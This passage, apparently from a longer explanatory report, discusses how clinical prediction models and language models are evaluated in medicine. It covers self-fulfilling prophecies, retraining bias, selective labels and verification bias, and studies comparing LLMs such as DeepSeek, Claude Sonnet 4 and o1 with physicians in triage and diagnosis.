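| Strongly adjusted towards the experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models have nearly the same AUROC. But for patients whose outcomes are unknown, the first model predicted far higher chances of recovery than the experts did. It was trained on a group in which 68% recovered, and the patients with unknown outcomes were much sicker. About 67% of them were in the most severe coma category, compared with 28% of the patients with known outcomes.

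The strongly adjusted model agrees with the experts largely because it gives almost everyone a low chance of recovery, including patients who recovered. Giving every patient with a known outcome a 68% chance would produce a Brier score of 0.218, better than either adjusted model's. Shen and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off and don't treat the experts' estimates as the truth. A doctor using such a model also can't know in advance which group a new patient will end up in.

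The known outcomes don't show who is closer to the truth. In Elmer and colleagues' data, 300 patients in the most severe coma category had a known outcome, and 63 of them (21%) recovered. For most of the patients who died after life support was withdrawn, experts put the chance of recovery with continued treatment close to zero. Doctors presumably withdrew life support from the worst cases, using scans and other findings that the nine facts leave out, but some of the difference could be due to experts being too pessimistic. All of these data come from one hospital.

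### How a model can stay accurate and harm patients

A model can also do harm through decisions less drastic than ending life support. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) proved in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that using a model can make patients' outcomes worse even when the model ranks patients as well as before, or better.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A medical center that has been treating everyone wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it decides to treat only those who are likely to live longest. Its model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones don't respond at all. With invented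 numbers for 1,000 patients, the result could be:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 500 with slow-growing tumours | 300 | 300 |
| Survivors among 500 with fast-growing tumours | 200 | 100 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

A hundred more patients die, and the model looks better because the two groups are now further apart.

The proof covers a simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one patient characteristic with two values. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose prediction is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the patients treated are those with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUROC can't fall after the model is introduced. Whether patients benefit depends on what doctors did before,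 since some patients gain treatment if nobody was getting it and some lose it if everybody was. This result holds however accurate the model was on old records, so good performance in external validation doesn't rule out harm to patients.

In a preprint of the same title, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) worked out what a change in AUROC means in each case:

| Who gets treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
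|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everybody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients expected to do well | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients expected to do well | Everybody | Harm | Benefit |

Few hospitals could use this table directly, because most were already treating some patients and not others, and an AUROC can change for other reasons. But the table does show that a rise or fall in AUROC isn't enough to tell whether a model helps or harms patients. In simulations, the AUROC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1, even when the treatment wasn't much more effective in one group than in the other.

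They also proved that if a model was calibrated on old records and is still calibrated once doctors use it to choose treatment, it had no effect on outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for patients for whom it made no difference. The proof assumes that each predicted risk belongs to only one kind of patient. In a model with many inputs, benefit to some patients with a 20% prediction could cancel out harm to others with the same prediction, and the model would stay calibrated despite considerably changing patients' outcomes.

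### Retraining on the model's own effects

When a model's accuracy seems to fall, retraining it on recent records can make it underestimate the risk patients face without treatment, because those records include the effects of the old model. In the example of 1,000 patients, a retrained model would give the 100 high-risk patients a 10% risk. If doctors treat only patients above 20%, they would stop treating these patients, whose risk would return to 50%. The next retrained model would then flag them again.

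Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, mathematically analysed what happens when a model is retrained on patients whose treatment was influenced by its earlier scores. They compare this to a flu vaccination campaign that makes flu look so rare that vaccination seems unnecessary. In their analysis, the model fits its data perfectly each time, so the bias doesn't come from poor fitting. They assume that each round has new but similar patients, that doctors intervene more when the score is higher, and that retraining uses only the latest records.

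The new prediction is then a function *h* of the old one. Suppose that a patient's risk is 50% without treatment, and that every extra point of predicted risk prompts enough treatment to lower it by 0.6 points:

new prediction = 50% − 0.6 × old prediction

Starting at 50%, the predictions go to 20%, 38%, 27% and 34%, then settle at about 31%. The model is then accurate only as a forecast of the risk that remains after doctors have responded to it. The patient gets moderate treatment and has a 31% risk, although the stronger treatment that followed the first prediction had lowered it to 20%. If doctors respond more strongly, so that each extra point of predicted risk lowers the actual risk by one point or more near the level where the two match, the predictions never settle and end up alternating between two values.

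Liley and colleagues also show that a better method of fitting the model can lower its measured accuracy, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

Retraining can also make a self-fulfilling prophecy worse. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that helps decide which patients get ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital doesn't offer it to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is under 10%. For patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem cell transplant, the model predicts 9%. The hospital refuses them ECMO, they die, and the retrained model predicts 0%. ECMO might meanwhile have improved enough to save some of them, but the hospital would have no data to show it.

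### Estimating the risk without the model's influence

Each remedy for these problems relies on an assumption that hospital records can't fully test.

One remedy is to predict the risk under a stated treatment, such as the risk of dying without ECMO, instead of the risk under whatever care patients happened to get. Such a prediction doesn't become wrong because the hospital starts treating more people. But it is hard to learn from records, because doctors choose whom to treat. For example, the 100 flagged patients, whose average untreated risk is 50%, might include 60 who look very ill and have a 70% risk without treatment, and 40 who have a 20% risk. Doctors treat 50 of the very ill patients and 10 of the others. Among the 40 patients left untreated, 13 have the outcome, so the untreated risk seems to be 33% instead of 50%.

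If the record shows who looked very ill, researchers can correct this by weighting. They count each of the 10 untreated very ill patients six times, to stand for all 60, and each of the 30 others one and a third times, to stand for all 40. This gives the correct result of 50 outcomes per 100 patients. If nobody recorded who looked very ill, the estimate stays at 33% and researchers cannot detect the error from the data. The method therefore assumes that the record contains everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. It also needs some untreated patients of each kind. Balcarcel and colleagues say that data from randomised trials are ideal for this reason, but such data are often unavailable.

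Researchers can also model the treatment that followed each score, so that retraining separates the patient's original risk from the effect of treatment. Lenert and colleagues recommend this approach, which assumes that the hospital recorded what clinicians did. Liley and colleagues add that it generally requires repeated measurements of each patient, because otherwise a fall in risk caused by treatment is hard to tell from a change in the disease or the patients.

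A more direct approach is to keep a randomly chosen group of patients for whom nobody sees the model's output. Their outcomes show how well the model predicts under ordinary care, and comparing them with other patients' outcomes shows whether using the model helps. This requires very few statistical assumptions, but it assumes that the model doesn't affect these patients indirectly. For example, a doctor who has seen hundreds of scores may start to recognise high-risk patients without seeing a score. The group's outcomes reflect the risk under ordinary care, not the untreated risk, because doctors still treat patients they are worried about.

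*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that held-back groups are difficult to set up and can raise serious ethical concerns. In the example of 1,000 patients, 9.5% have the outcome if nobody is treated. At that rate, observing 100 outcomes, a common minimum for testing a model, would take about 1,050 held-back patients. If doctors would not have treated any of them without the model, about 42 would have an outcome that treatment guided by the model could have prevented. Before setting up such a group, a hospital can check whether the predictions are changing outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes an algorithm that does this by running an intervention test on a set number of cases and returning a yes-or-no answer. The hospital can repeat the test later if the answer might have changed.

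Expert judgement is the remaining option when holding back the model or continuing treatment would be unacceptable, or when the patients have already died. It assumes that experts can estimate a course of events they rarely see. This is a strong assumption after cardiac arrest, because the experts learned from patients whose life support other doctors had withdrawn, and so may share the pessimism that the study is trying to measure. The reviews by Elmer and colleagues also took 1,032 hours of experts' time, or about 43 minutes per patient. A hospital could do this for a sample of deaths, but probably not for routine monitoring.

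## When the outcome is known only for some patients

Treatment can change an outcome or hide it, as when doctors withdraw life support. An outcome can also be missing because nobody looked for it. Emergency doctors confirm a blocked coronary artery by catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. If a doctor attributes a woman's chest pain to acid reflux and sends her home without this test, the hospital's database may contain no outcome to compare with the prediction.

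Outcomes known only for patients whom a physician chose to test, admit or treat are called selective labels. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that testing a new system is difficult because the data come from the same decisions that people hope to improve.

Researchers who study diagnostic tests call a closely related problem verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer. Studies of clinical AI often have the same gap. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* describes a model for diagnosing appendicitis that researchers built on data from 551 children who had all had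 surgery, so the data included no children whose doctors had decided against operating. In *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, a review of tests for thyroid nodules, verification bias was the most frequent source of bias, because pathologists had mostly examined only the nodules that surgeons removed.

### How selective testing distorts accuracy

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model flags 200 patients, and 80 of them have it. Doctors can't see the model's output, but they notice many of the symptoms the model uses, so they test 90% of the flagged patients and 10% of the others.

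| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 200 | 800 |
| Patients with the disease | 80 | 20 |
| Patients tested | 180 | 80 |
| Tested patients with the disease | 72 | 2 |

The model's true sensitivity is 80% (80 of 100) and its true specificity is 87% (780 of 900). Researchers who had only the test results would calculate a sensitivity of 97% (72 of 74) and a specificity of 42% (78 of 186).

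Both errors arise because most unflagged patients were never tested. Doctors didn't test 18 of the 20 people the model missed, so it seems to miss almost nobody. They also didn't test 702 of the 780 healthy people it correctly left unflagged, so its false alarm rate seems much higher than it is. The PPV of 40% is correct because it depends only on flagged patients, and the tested ones are typical of that group.

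### The Begg-Greenes correction

The standard repair is named after the statisticians Begg and Greenes. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it takes the share of tested patients who have the disease and applies it to the untested patients with the same result. Here, 40% of the tested flagged patients had the disease, so 8 of the 20 untested ones should have it too. Among the unflagged patients the share was 2.5%, which gives 18 of the 720 untested ones. The totals are then 80 and 20, and the sensitivity is:

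(0.40 × 200) ÷ (0.40 × 200 + 0.025 × 800) = 80%

The same method gives a specificity of 87%. The correction can make a large difference in real data. When *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied it to a breast cancer test that examines cells drawn out with a needle, the estimated sensitivity fell from 97% to 86%.

The correction is unreliable when a model misses few patients. In the example, it depends on two people, each counted as ten. If doctors had tested four of the 20 missed patients instead of two, the corrected sensitivity would be 67%. There is also about a 12% chance that they would have tested none, which would make it 100%.

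A larger study would solve that problem, but the correction would still depend on the assumption that, among patients with the same flag, doctors chose whom to test without regard to who had the disease. Suppose instead that they tested the unflagged patients who looked grey and sweaty, and nobody recorded those signs. They still test 80 people, but now find 10 with the disease. Applying that 12.5% to all 800 unflagged patients gives an estimate of 100 missed patients and a sensitivity of 44%. The uncorrected figure would have been 88%, which is much closer to the true 80%.

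If the doctors had relied on something in the record, such as age or chest pain, researchers could apply the correction separately within each age group or symptom. Like the weighting used to estimate untreated risk, this fails when doctors relied on signs that nobody recorded, and for kinds of patients no doctor ever tests. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that researchers can rarely reasonably assume every patient has some chance of being tested. Shen and colleagues raise the problem of unrecorded signs for recovery after cardiac arrest, where things staff saw at the bedside may affect whether the outcome is known.

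### Testing for heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, faced both problems when they studied how doctors decide whom to test for a blocked coronary artery. They used data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a catheterization or a stress test, which monitors the heart under strain, in 2.9% of visits. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later had a stent or bypass surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result. They trained a model to predict that result from information the hospital had when the patient arrived, then applied it to patients held out of the training data.

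Needless tests were easier to study because tested patients have results. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, only 1.1% of tests were positive, compared with 42.9% in the highest fifth. The researchers estimated that testing cost $1.35 million per year of life gained in the lowest fifth and $46,000 in the highest. The average was about $90,000, which looks like reasonable value, but 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life gained.

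The model's predictions could not be checked against test results for patients whom doctors did not test. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group, but that shows only that their decisions differed from the model's predictions. If those predictions were correct, the untested high-risk patients would have included 2,738 more positives, in a sample where doctors had found 266. The researchers thought this implausible and traced part of the problem to the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity that was available to the doctors but not included in the model. When they added it for the patients who had one, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested patients. Doctors therefore had good reasons for not testing many of these patients.

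Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked for outcomes that could be seen without the test. They counted deaths, newly diagnosed heart damage and dangerous heart rhythms in the 30 days after the visit. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test if the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, too low to justify testing all of them. But it was 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next, which together made up only 0.9% of untested patients. The true rates may be higher, because events other than deaths counted only if the patient came back to the same health system.

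Among the highest-risk untested patients who did not have an ECG, 4.3% had an event within 30 days. Frailty probably doesn't explain why these patients went untested, because a doctor who suspected a heart problem but judged a patient too frail for invasive treatment would still order an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

The most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some triage teams send more patients for testing than others, and a patient's team depends on when she arrives. After adjusting for the hour, weekday and time of year, the researchers treated arrival on a high-testing or low-testing shift as close to random. Overall, patients on high-testing shifts did no better. Among the fifth of patients at highest risk, however, arriving on the highest-testing shifts rather than the lowest-testing ones reduced deaths within a year by 2.6 percentage points, or about a third.

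This result assumes that shifts affect health only through testing, but a team that tests more might also be more careful in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care in general would also have helped low-risk patients, who did no better on shifts that tested more. This only partly answers the objection, because careful staff may do the most good for the sickest patients. The shifts also provide no evidence about patients whom every team would leave untested. The estimate of how many patients doctors missed ranges from 16% to nearly 100% of the number they currently test, depending on which risk groups benefit from testing. The low figure counts only the highest-risk fifth, where deaths clearly fell on shifts that tested more. The high figure counts every group in which testing looks cost-effective, based on the patients doctors did test.

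The findings on needless and missed tests held up in a national sample of 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, although those data came from insurance claims and had no shift times. The researchers estimated that 53% of tests in this sample were needless and that the number of missed patients was at least 18% of the number tested.

### Comparing doctors who test at different rates

Researchers can also use differences between decision-makers to score a model directly. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) introduced a method for this called contraction. The paper's main example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge releases him. The method starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge and removes those the model ranks as riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares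 the number of remaining defendants who failed to return with the number for the stricter judge.

In medical testing, the doctor who tests the most corresponds to the lenient judge. Suppose two doctors each see 1,000 randomly assigned patients.

| | Tests | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 300 | 60 |
| Doctor B | 100 | 30 |
| The 100 of A's tested patients whom the model ranks highest | 100 | 42 |

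With the same number of tests, using A's judgement and then the model's ranking finds 42 cases, while using B's judgement finds 30. This comparison doesn't require guessing any missing results, because A tested all of the patients in the last row. It holds even if both doctors relied on signs that aren't in the record.

The method works only if doctors test at different rates. If A and B both tested 100 patients, there would be no patients to remove and the model's ranking would not be used. The method also can't evaluate a policy of testing more than 300 patients, or a model that would choose patients A didn't test. Patients must be assigned to doctors at random, which isn't the case if the senior doctor takes the hardest cases. Since all the evidence comes from one doctor's patients, that doctor must have seen many of them.

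Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and work out what several decision-makers can reveal in principle. For two doctors, their formula for how common the disease is divides the extra cases by the extra tests:

(60 − 30) ÷ (300 − 100) = 15%

This is the rate among patients whom A would test and B would not. It equals the rate among all 1,000 patients only if the patients on whom the doctors differ are as likely to be ill as everyone else with a similar record. That is hard to believe in medicine, because doctors tend to agree about people who look very ill or very well. Chen, Li and Mao describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong and derive bounds for when those conditions fail.

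### Filling in the missing outcomes

The most reliable solution is to test some patients whom doctors would not have tested. Suppose researchers test all 200 patients the AI flagged and a random 200 of the 800 it did not, and find 80 cases in the first group and 5 in the second. Because they tested only a quarter of the unflagged patients, the 5 cases represent about 20 among all 800. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 80 out of 100, or 80%. Without this correction, it would be 80 out of 85, or 94%. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* warns that researchers often sample this way but forget the correction.

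Finding each missed case takes 40 tests. That is acceptable for a sputum sample or a records review, which mainly takes time. But catheterization can cause a stroke or kidney failure, and few ethics committees would approve it for people who seem well. *Automated Medical Records Review for Mild Cognitive Impairment and Dementia* used 500 random patients from each of two Boston hospitals to estimate how common each type of patient was, then used those shares to reweight the error rates from a sample with unusually many dementia cases.

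Waiting for outcomes requires fewer tests but takes longer. Researchers can follow patients for longer, or link their records to a cancer or death registry, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did with US Social Security data. Registries also include outcomes for patients who went to another hospital. *Beyond overall accuracy*, which reviews AI for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, describes a study of people who lived with a tuberculosis patient. A routine single sputum test found only 7 of the 23 people who had the disease at the start. More than 30% of those with a high AI score and a negative routine test were found to have tuberculosis after more intensive sampling or follow-up, so some of the AI's apparent false positives were correct.

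Linkage requires permission and reliable identifiers, and a registry includes only diagnosed conditions. The length of follow-up is also a compromise. A slow-growing cancer may still be undetected after 30 days, but by five years some of the detected cancers will have started after the index time, and the model will wrongly appear to have missed them.

If neither testing nor waiting is possible, researchers can report a range. In the example of 1,000 patients, if they know nothing about the untested ones, the sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 98%. It would be 9% if all 720 untested unflagged patients were ill and the 20 untested flagged ones were not, and 98% in the opposite case. That range is too wide to be useful. If they assume that untested patients are between half and twice as likely to be ill as tested patients with the same flag, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%.

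*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) recommends reporting ranges of this kind, with the assumption chosen from knowledge of the field. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also derives only ranges when the decision-maker had information missing from the record. It gives single figures only if the record explains which patients have a known outcome and every kind of patient had some chance of having one. Ranges require no extra patients, but anyone who doubts the assumption must also doubt the range.

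### When an untested patient can count as healthy

Many studies instead label untested patients as healthy. In the example, this gives a specificity of 86% and a PPV of 36%, both close to the true values of 87% and 40%. But the sensitivity is still 97%, far above the true 80%. When few untested patients have the disease, counting them all as healthy can therefore be reasonable for estimating false alarms, but not for estimating how many sick patients a model misses.

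Counting patients without a confirmed outcome as disease-free is also defensible if the disease would soon have caused symptoms and the researchers would have heard about them. Untreated appendicitis usually gets worse within days, so a child who is well at a follow-up call two weeks later almost certainly didn't have it. The assumption is harder to defend for a small prostate cancer, which can go unnoticed for years.

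Another possible justification for labeling an untested patient as negative, used by some researchers, is that many doctors would consistently have decided against the test. This is sensible for a heart test in a patient with a sprained ankle, although in rare cases the patients with blocked arteries in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data did have foot or ankle complaints. It is risky when all the doctors share a blind spot, because the patients they overlook, whom a good model might find, are then labeled negative.

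Counting untested patients as healthy does the most harm when doctors test some groups less than others. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) cites lower rates of colon cancer screening for Black patients and biases in how doctors evaluate women's hearts. Suppose two groups are equally ill but doctors test one half as often. About half as many of that group's cases will be recorded, and a model trained on those records will learn that the group is healthier. The model will then appear well calibrated for both groups when tested on the same hospital's records, because the labels contain the same error as the predictions.

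## Comparing the model with physicians' past decisions

Patient records nearly always include the physician's decision, even when the outcome is missing or treatment has changed it. Researchers therefore often compare a model's advice with that decision. Some count the physician's decision as the correct answer. Others score both the model and the physician against later information, such as the final diagnosis. Still others ask experts to judge both the model's advice and the physician's decision.

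The choice of what counts as the correct answer can reverse the result. Suppose a doctor and a model each decide whether the same 100 patients need admission. They agree on 80 patients and are both correct for 75 of them. On the other 20, the model is correct for 12 and the doctor for 8. If the doctor's decisions count as the correct answers, the model is 80% accurate and the doctor 100% accurate by definition. If the correct answers are what the patients turned out to need, the model is 87% accurate and the doctor 83%. Scoring against an expert panel's judgments would give similar figures only if the panel could tell who was right about the 20 disputed patients.

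### The physician's decision as the correct answer

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) compared seven language models with 25 emergency physicians at AHEPA University General Hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The physicians sorted 39,375 arriving patients between June 2024 and July 2025 using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Each model received each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs if staff had recorded them, and was asked for an ESI level, a clinic to send the patient to, and whether the patient needed admission. The physicians' decisions were the reference standard for all three, and the study did not follow up the patients.

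| Model | Same ESI level as the physician | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 59.4% | 0.467 | 0.22 levels more urgent |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.465 | 0.38 levels more urgent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.402 | 0.46 levels more urgent |
| Qwen | 36.7% | 0.304 | 0.67 levels more urgent |
| Grok | 34.2% | 0.261 | 0.74 levels more urgent |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.258 | 0.26 levels more urgent |
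| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.176 | 0.15 levels more urgent |

Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It takes the squared gap between the model's level and the physician's, averaged over all patients, and compares it with the gap that would remain if someone shuffled the model's levels at random among the patients:

weighted kappa = 1 − (actual squared gap ÷ squared gap after shuffling)

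Perfect agreement gives 1, and a model that put every patient in the same level would get 0, however many physicians' decisions it happened to match. Gemini matched far fewer decisions exactly than DeepSeek did but has almost the same kappa, which can happen when most of a model's misses are by a single level. (The paper's abstract gives Claude Sonnet 4 the same kappa as DeepSeek, but the detailed results, including a comparison on identical patients, put it clearly lower.)

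These figures measure agreement with physicians, not accuracy. The study counts a model as wrong whenever it differs from the physician, even if the physician was wrong. If the model agrees with physicians in a share *a* of cases, and the physicians are wrong in a smaller share *e*, the model's true accuracy can be anywhere from *a* − *e*, if it repeated all of their mistakes, to *a* + *e*, if it corrected all of them. If the physicians had misjudged 15% of the patients, DeepSeek's accuracy would lie between 44% and 74%, and Gemini's between 29% and 59%. Because these ranges overlap, agreement alone can't show which model is more accurate.

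Very large disagreements are still informative. GPT-5 Instant recommended admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted, and the physicians are unlikely to have been wrong about most of the others. Smaller disagreements are harder to interpret. All seven models, on average, rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, which Nedos and colleagues describe as over-triage. But if a physician puts a man with stomach pain at level 3, a model puts him at the more urgent level 2, and he collapses in the waiting room an hour later, the model's answer still counts as an error. Nedos and colleagues call for prospective studies that look at what happens to the patients.

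Agreement with physicians' past decisions also depends on information about local arrangements. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best results at choosing a clinic, but for orthopaedics its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.018. The hospital has no orthopaedics department and handles only a few urgent orthopaedic cases, although the instructions to the models listed orthopaedics as an option. A model that sent a patient with a broken wrist to orthopaedics may have lacked information about how the hospital works.

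The researchers excluded answers that were in the wrong format or named a clinic that doesn't exist, which removed 9.6% of DeepSeek's answers and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Counting these as disagreements would lower DeepSeek's exact agreement from 59.4% to 53.7%.

### When the model that agrees most finds least

A model can agree closely with physicians and still perform poorly. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) used six language models to judge whether emergency physicians had missed a chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis. In each of the 288 visits, from nine hospitals, the patient had either gone home and returned for admission within 72 hours or moved from an ordinary ward to intensive care within 24 hours. Two emergency physicians reviewed every visit and, after settling their disagreements, found 39 missed opportunities.

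| | Agreement with individual reviewers (1 is perfect) | Missed opportunities found, of 39 | False alarms, of 249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 10 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 28 | 103 |

GPT-5 mini agreed with the reviewers almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.78 on the same scale), yet it overlooked about three-quarters of the missed opportunities they were looking for. This was mostly because missed opportunities were rare. A program that always answered "no" would match the final verdict in 86% of visits and find none of them. Claude Sonnet 4 found nearly three times as many as GPT-5 mini but raised over three times as many false alarms. Marks and colleagues conclude that a model's agreement with physicians is distinct from its ability to screen well. A hospital that wants a sensitive first screen would probably prefer the model that agreed least with the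 reviewers.

The physicians' judgments were an inconsistent standard. The two reviewers disagreed about roughly 18% of the visits (about 52), more than the number of missed opportunities they eventually settled on.

### Experts judge the physician and the AI

Experts who compare the model's advice with the physician's can give the model credit when the physician was wrong. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, used this method at Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual urgent care clinic. Patients first answer about 25 questions in a chat. An AI system from K Health combines the answers with the patient's health record and suggests diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then sees the patient by video and makes the decisions.

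Between 12 June and 14 July 2024, adults with acute symptoms made 1,023 visits. The study covers 461 of them:

| Step | Visits removed | Visits left |
|---|---|---|
| All acute visits | | 1,023 |
| Symptoms outside five groups (respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye, dental) | 290 | 733 |
| Incomplete records | 94 | 639 |
| AI withheld its advice because of low confidence | 133 | 506 |
| A clinician who was not a physician handled the visit | 45 | 461 |

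The AI and the physician agreed in 262 of the 461 visits (57%), under a strict definition that required them to match on the diagnosis group, the drug and its dose, the laboratory tests and the referrals. Four physicians with at least ten years' experience then reviewed all 199 disagreements and a random 85 of the agreements. The analysis weighted those 85 to represent all 262. Two reviewers rated each case separately, and a third joined if their ratings were more than one step apart.

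| Rating | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The reviewers rated the AI and the physician equally in 67.9% of visits, the AI higher in 20.8% and the physician higher in 11.3%. Almost every choice in the study's design could have widened or narrowed the AI's lead.

The exclusions probably widened the AI's lead over the physicians. The researchers chose the five symptom groups in advance because earlier work had shown the AI to be accurate on them. They also left out the 133 visits in which the AI was unsure. If those visits counted as less than optimal for the AI, its share of optimal ratings would fall from 77% to about 60%. The physicians' share would stay at 67% if they did as well in those visits as in the others. Counting this way is harsh on the AI, because the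 system is designed to leave doubtful cases to the physician. But because those visits were left out, the result applies only to patients about whom the AI was confident.

The rating scale also favored the AI. "Optimal" meant an appropriate diagnosis and treatment that followed the guidelines, and K Health had built rules based on guidelines into the system. The AI's advantage was largest for urinary complaints, where reviewers rated it higher in 40.8% of visits and the physician higher in 9.2%. These visits made up a fifth of the total and produced about two-thirds of the AI's net lead. Across all complaints, reviewers' most common reason for preferring the AI was that the physician had skipped a useful test or prescribed a treatment without one. The study had no follow-up data, so it is unknown whether those patients did any worse.

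The reviewers could also tell whose advice they were rating, because the AI's suggestions came in a fixed structure while physicians' decisions were partly free text. Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced bias. The AI's lead in optimal ratings amounts to about 46 visits, and it would disappear if reviewers had overrated the AI or underrated the physician in about one in four of the 199 disagreements. These were often close calls, as 114 of the 199 needed a third reviewer. The reported agreement between reviewers was high, with a kappa of 0.76, but it was calculated from their final ratings, which they recorded after discussing the cases on which they had differed widely.

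K Health paid for the study, and its employees extracted and analysed data and took part in the expert review. Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University and Joshua Pevnick of Cedars-Sinai were responsible for the design, and they led the interpretation with a Cedars-Sinai colleague. Cedars-Sinai, however, is K Health's partner in the clinic. Nothing in the paper suggests that anyone skewed a rating, but blinding matters most when some of the people involved have a stake in the result.

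The comparison may, however, understate the AI's lead, because the physicians could see its advice before deciding. They had to scroll down to it, and nobody recorded who did. A physician who adopted a good suggestion would score higher than one working alone, which would shrink the AI's lead. Zeltzer and colleagues therefore call their result a conservative estimate of how much the AI could improve care. This is plausible but not certain, because some physicians may have followed bad advice and scored lower. Since the physicians could see the advice, the 57% agreement is also not agreement between two independent opinions.

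### Physicians and a model scored against the final diagnosis

The Boston emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether the correct diagnosis was on a list from OpenAI's o1 or from one of two physicians, and blinded its raters. The published version has only 76 cases, so counts of patients are easier to judge than percentages:

| Patients with an exact or very close diagnosis, of 76 | o1 | Better physician | Other physician |
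|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 | 42 | 38 |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 55 | 47 | 40 |
| Admission | 62 | 60 | 53 |

The model's lead over the better physician shrinks from nine patients to two as more information becomes available. A lead of nine out of 76 is a real difference on these patients, but a few different patients or a different pair of physicians could change it a lot.

Blinding required extra steps because language models and physicians write differently. A program extracted the diagnoses from each answer, a second language model spelled out abbreviations such as "PE", and the researchers cut every answer to a ranked list of five. An emergency physician compared 100 converted lists with the originals and found one error. The two raters also guessed the source of each list. In an earlier version with 79 cases, they chose "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists, so the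 blinding worked. Zeltzer's team could perhaps have done something similar, though a treatment plan is harder to standardize than a list of diseases.

The comparison with physicians was less realistic. The two physicians were internal medicine specialists, not emergency doctors. They read the charts of patients they never met, and nobody relied on their answers. The study did not score the diagnoses of the doctors who had treated the patients, so it can't show whether o1 would have done better than those doctors. It also included only patients admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care, which left out people sent home with a sprain or a virus. Neither the physicians nor the model lost points for listing a serious but wrong diagnosis.

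The researchers have been fairly careful about their conclusions. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), study co-author Adam Rodman calls the claim modest, saying that the model's diagnostic skill holds up on real clinical data and is not an artefact of tidy written cases. He adds that simply deploying the model might make no difference to patients. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026), he says the model would probably have done worse on the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. His co-author Raj Manrai says in the same article that the findings don't support replacing doctors, "despite what some companies are likely to say".

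David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who had no part in the study, told Michigan Public that the model might be accurate enough to use. But he said that reaching a tricky final diagnosis isn't typical of medicine, where outcomes are subtler. Brodeur and colleagues similarly acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where the patient should go next, and that a correct diagnosis is only part of that.

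### Microsoft's simulated cases

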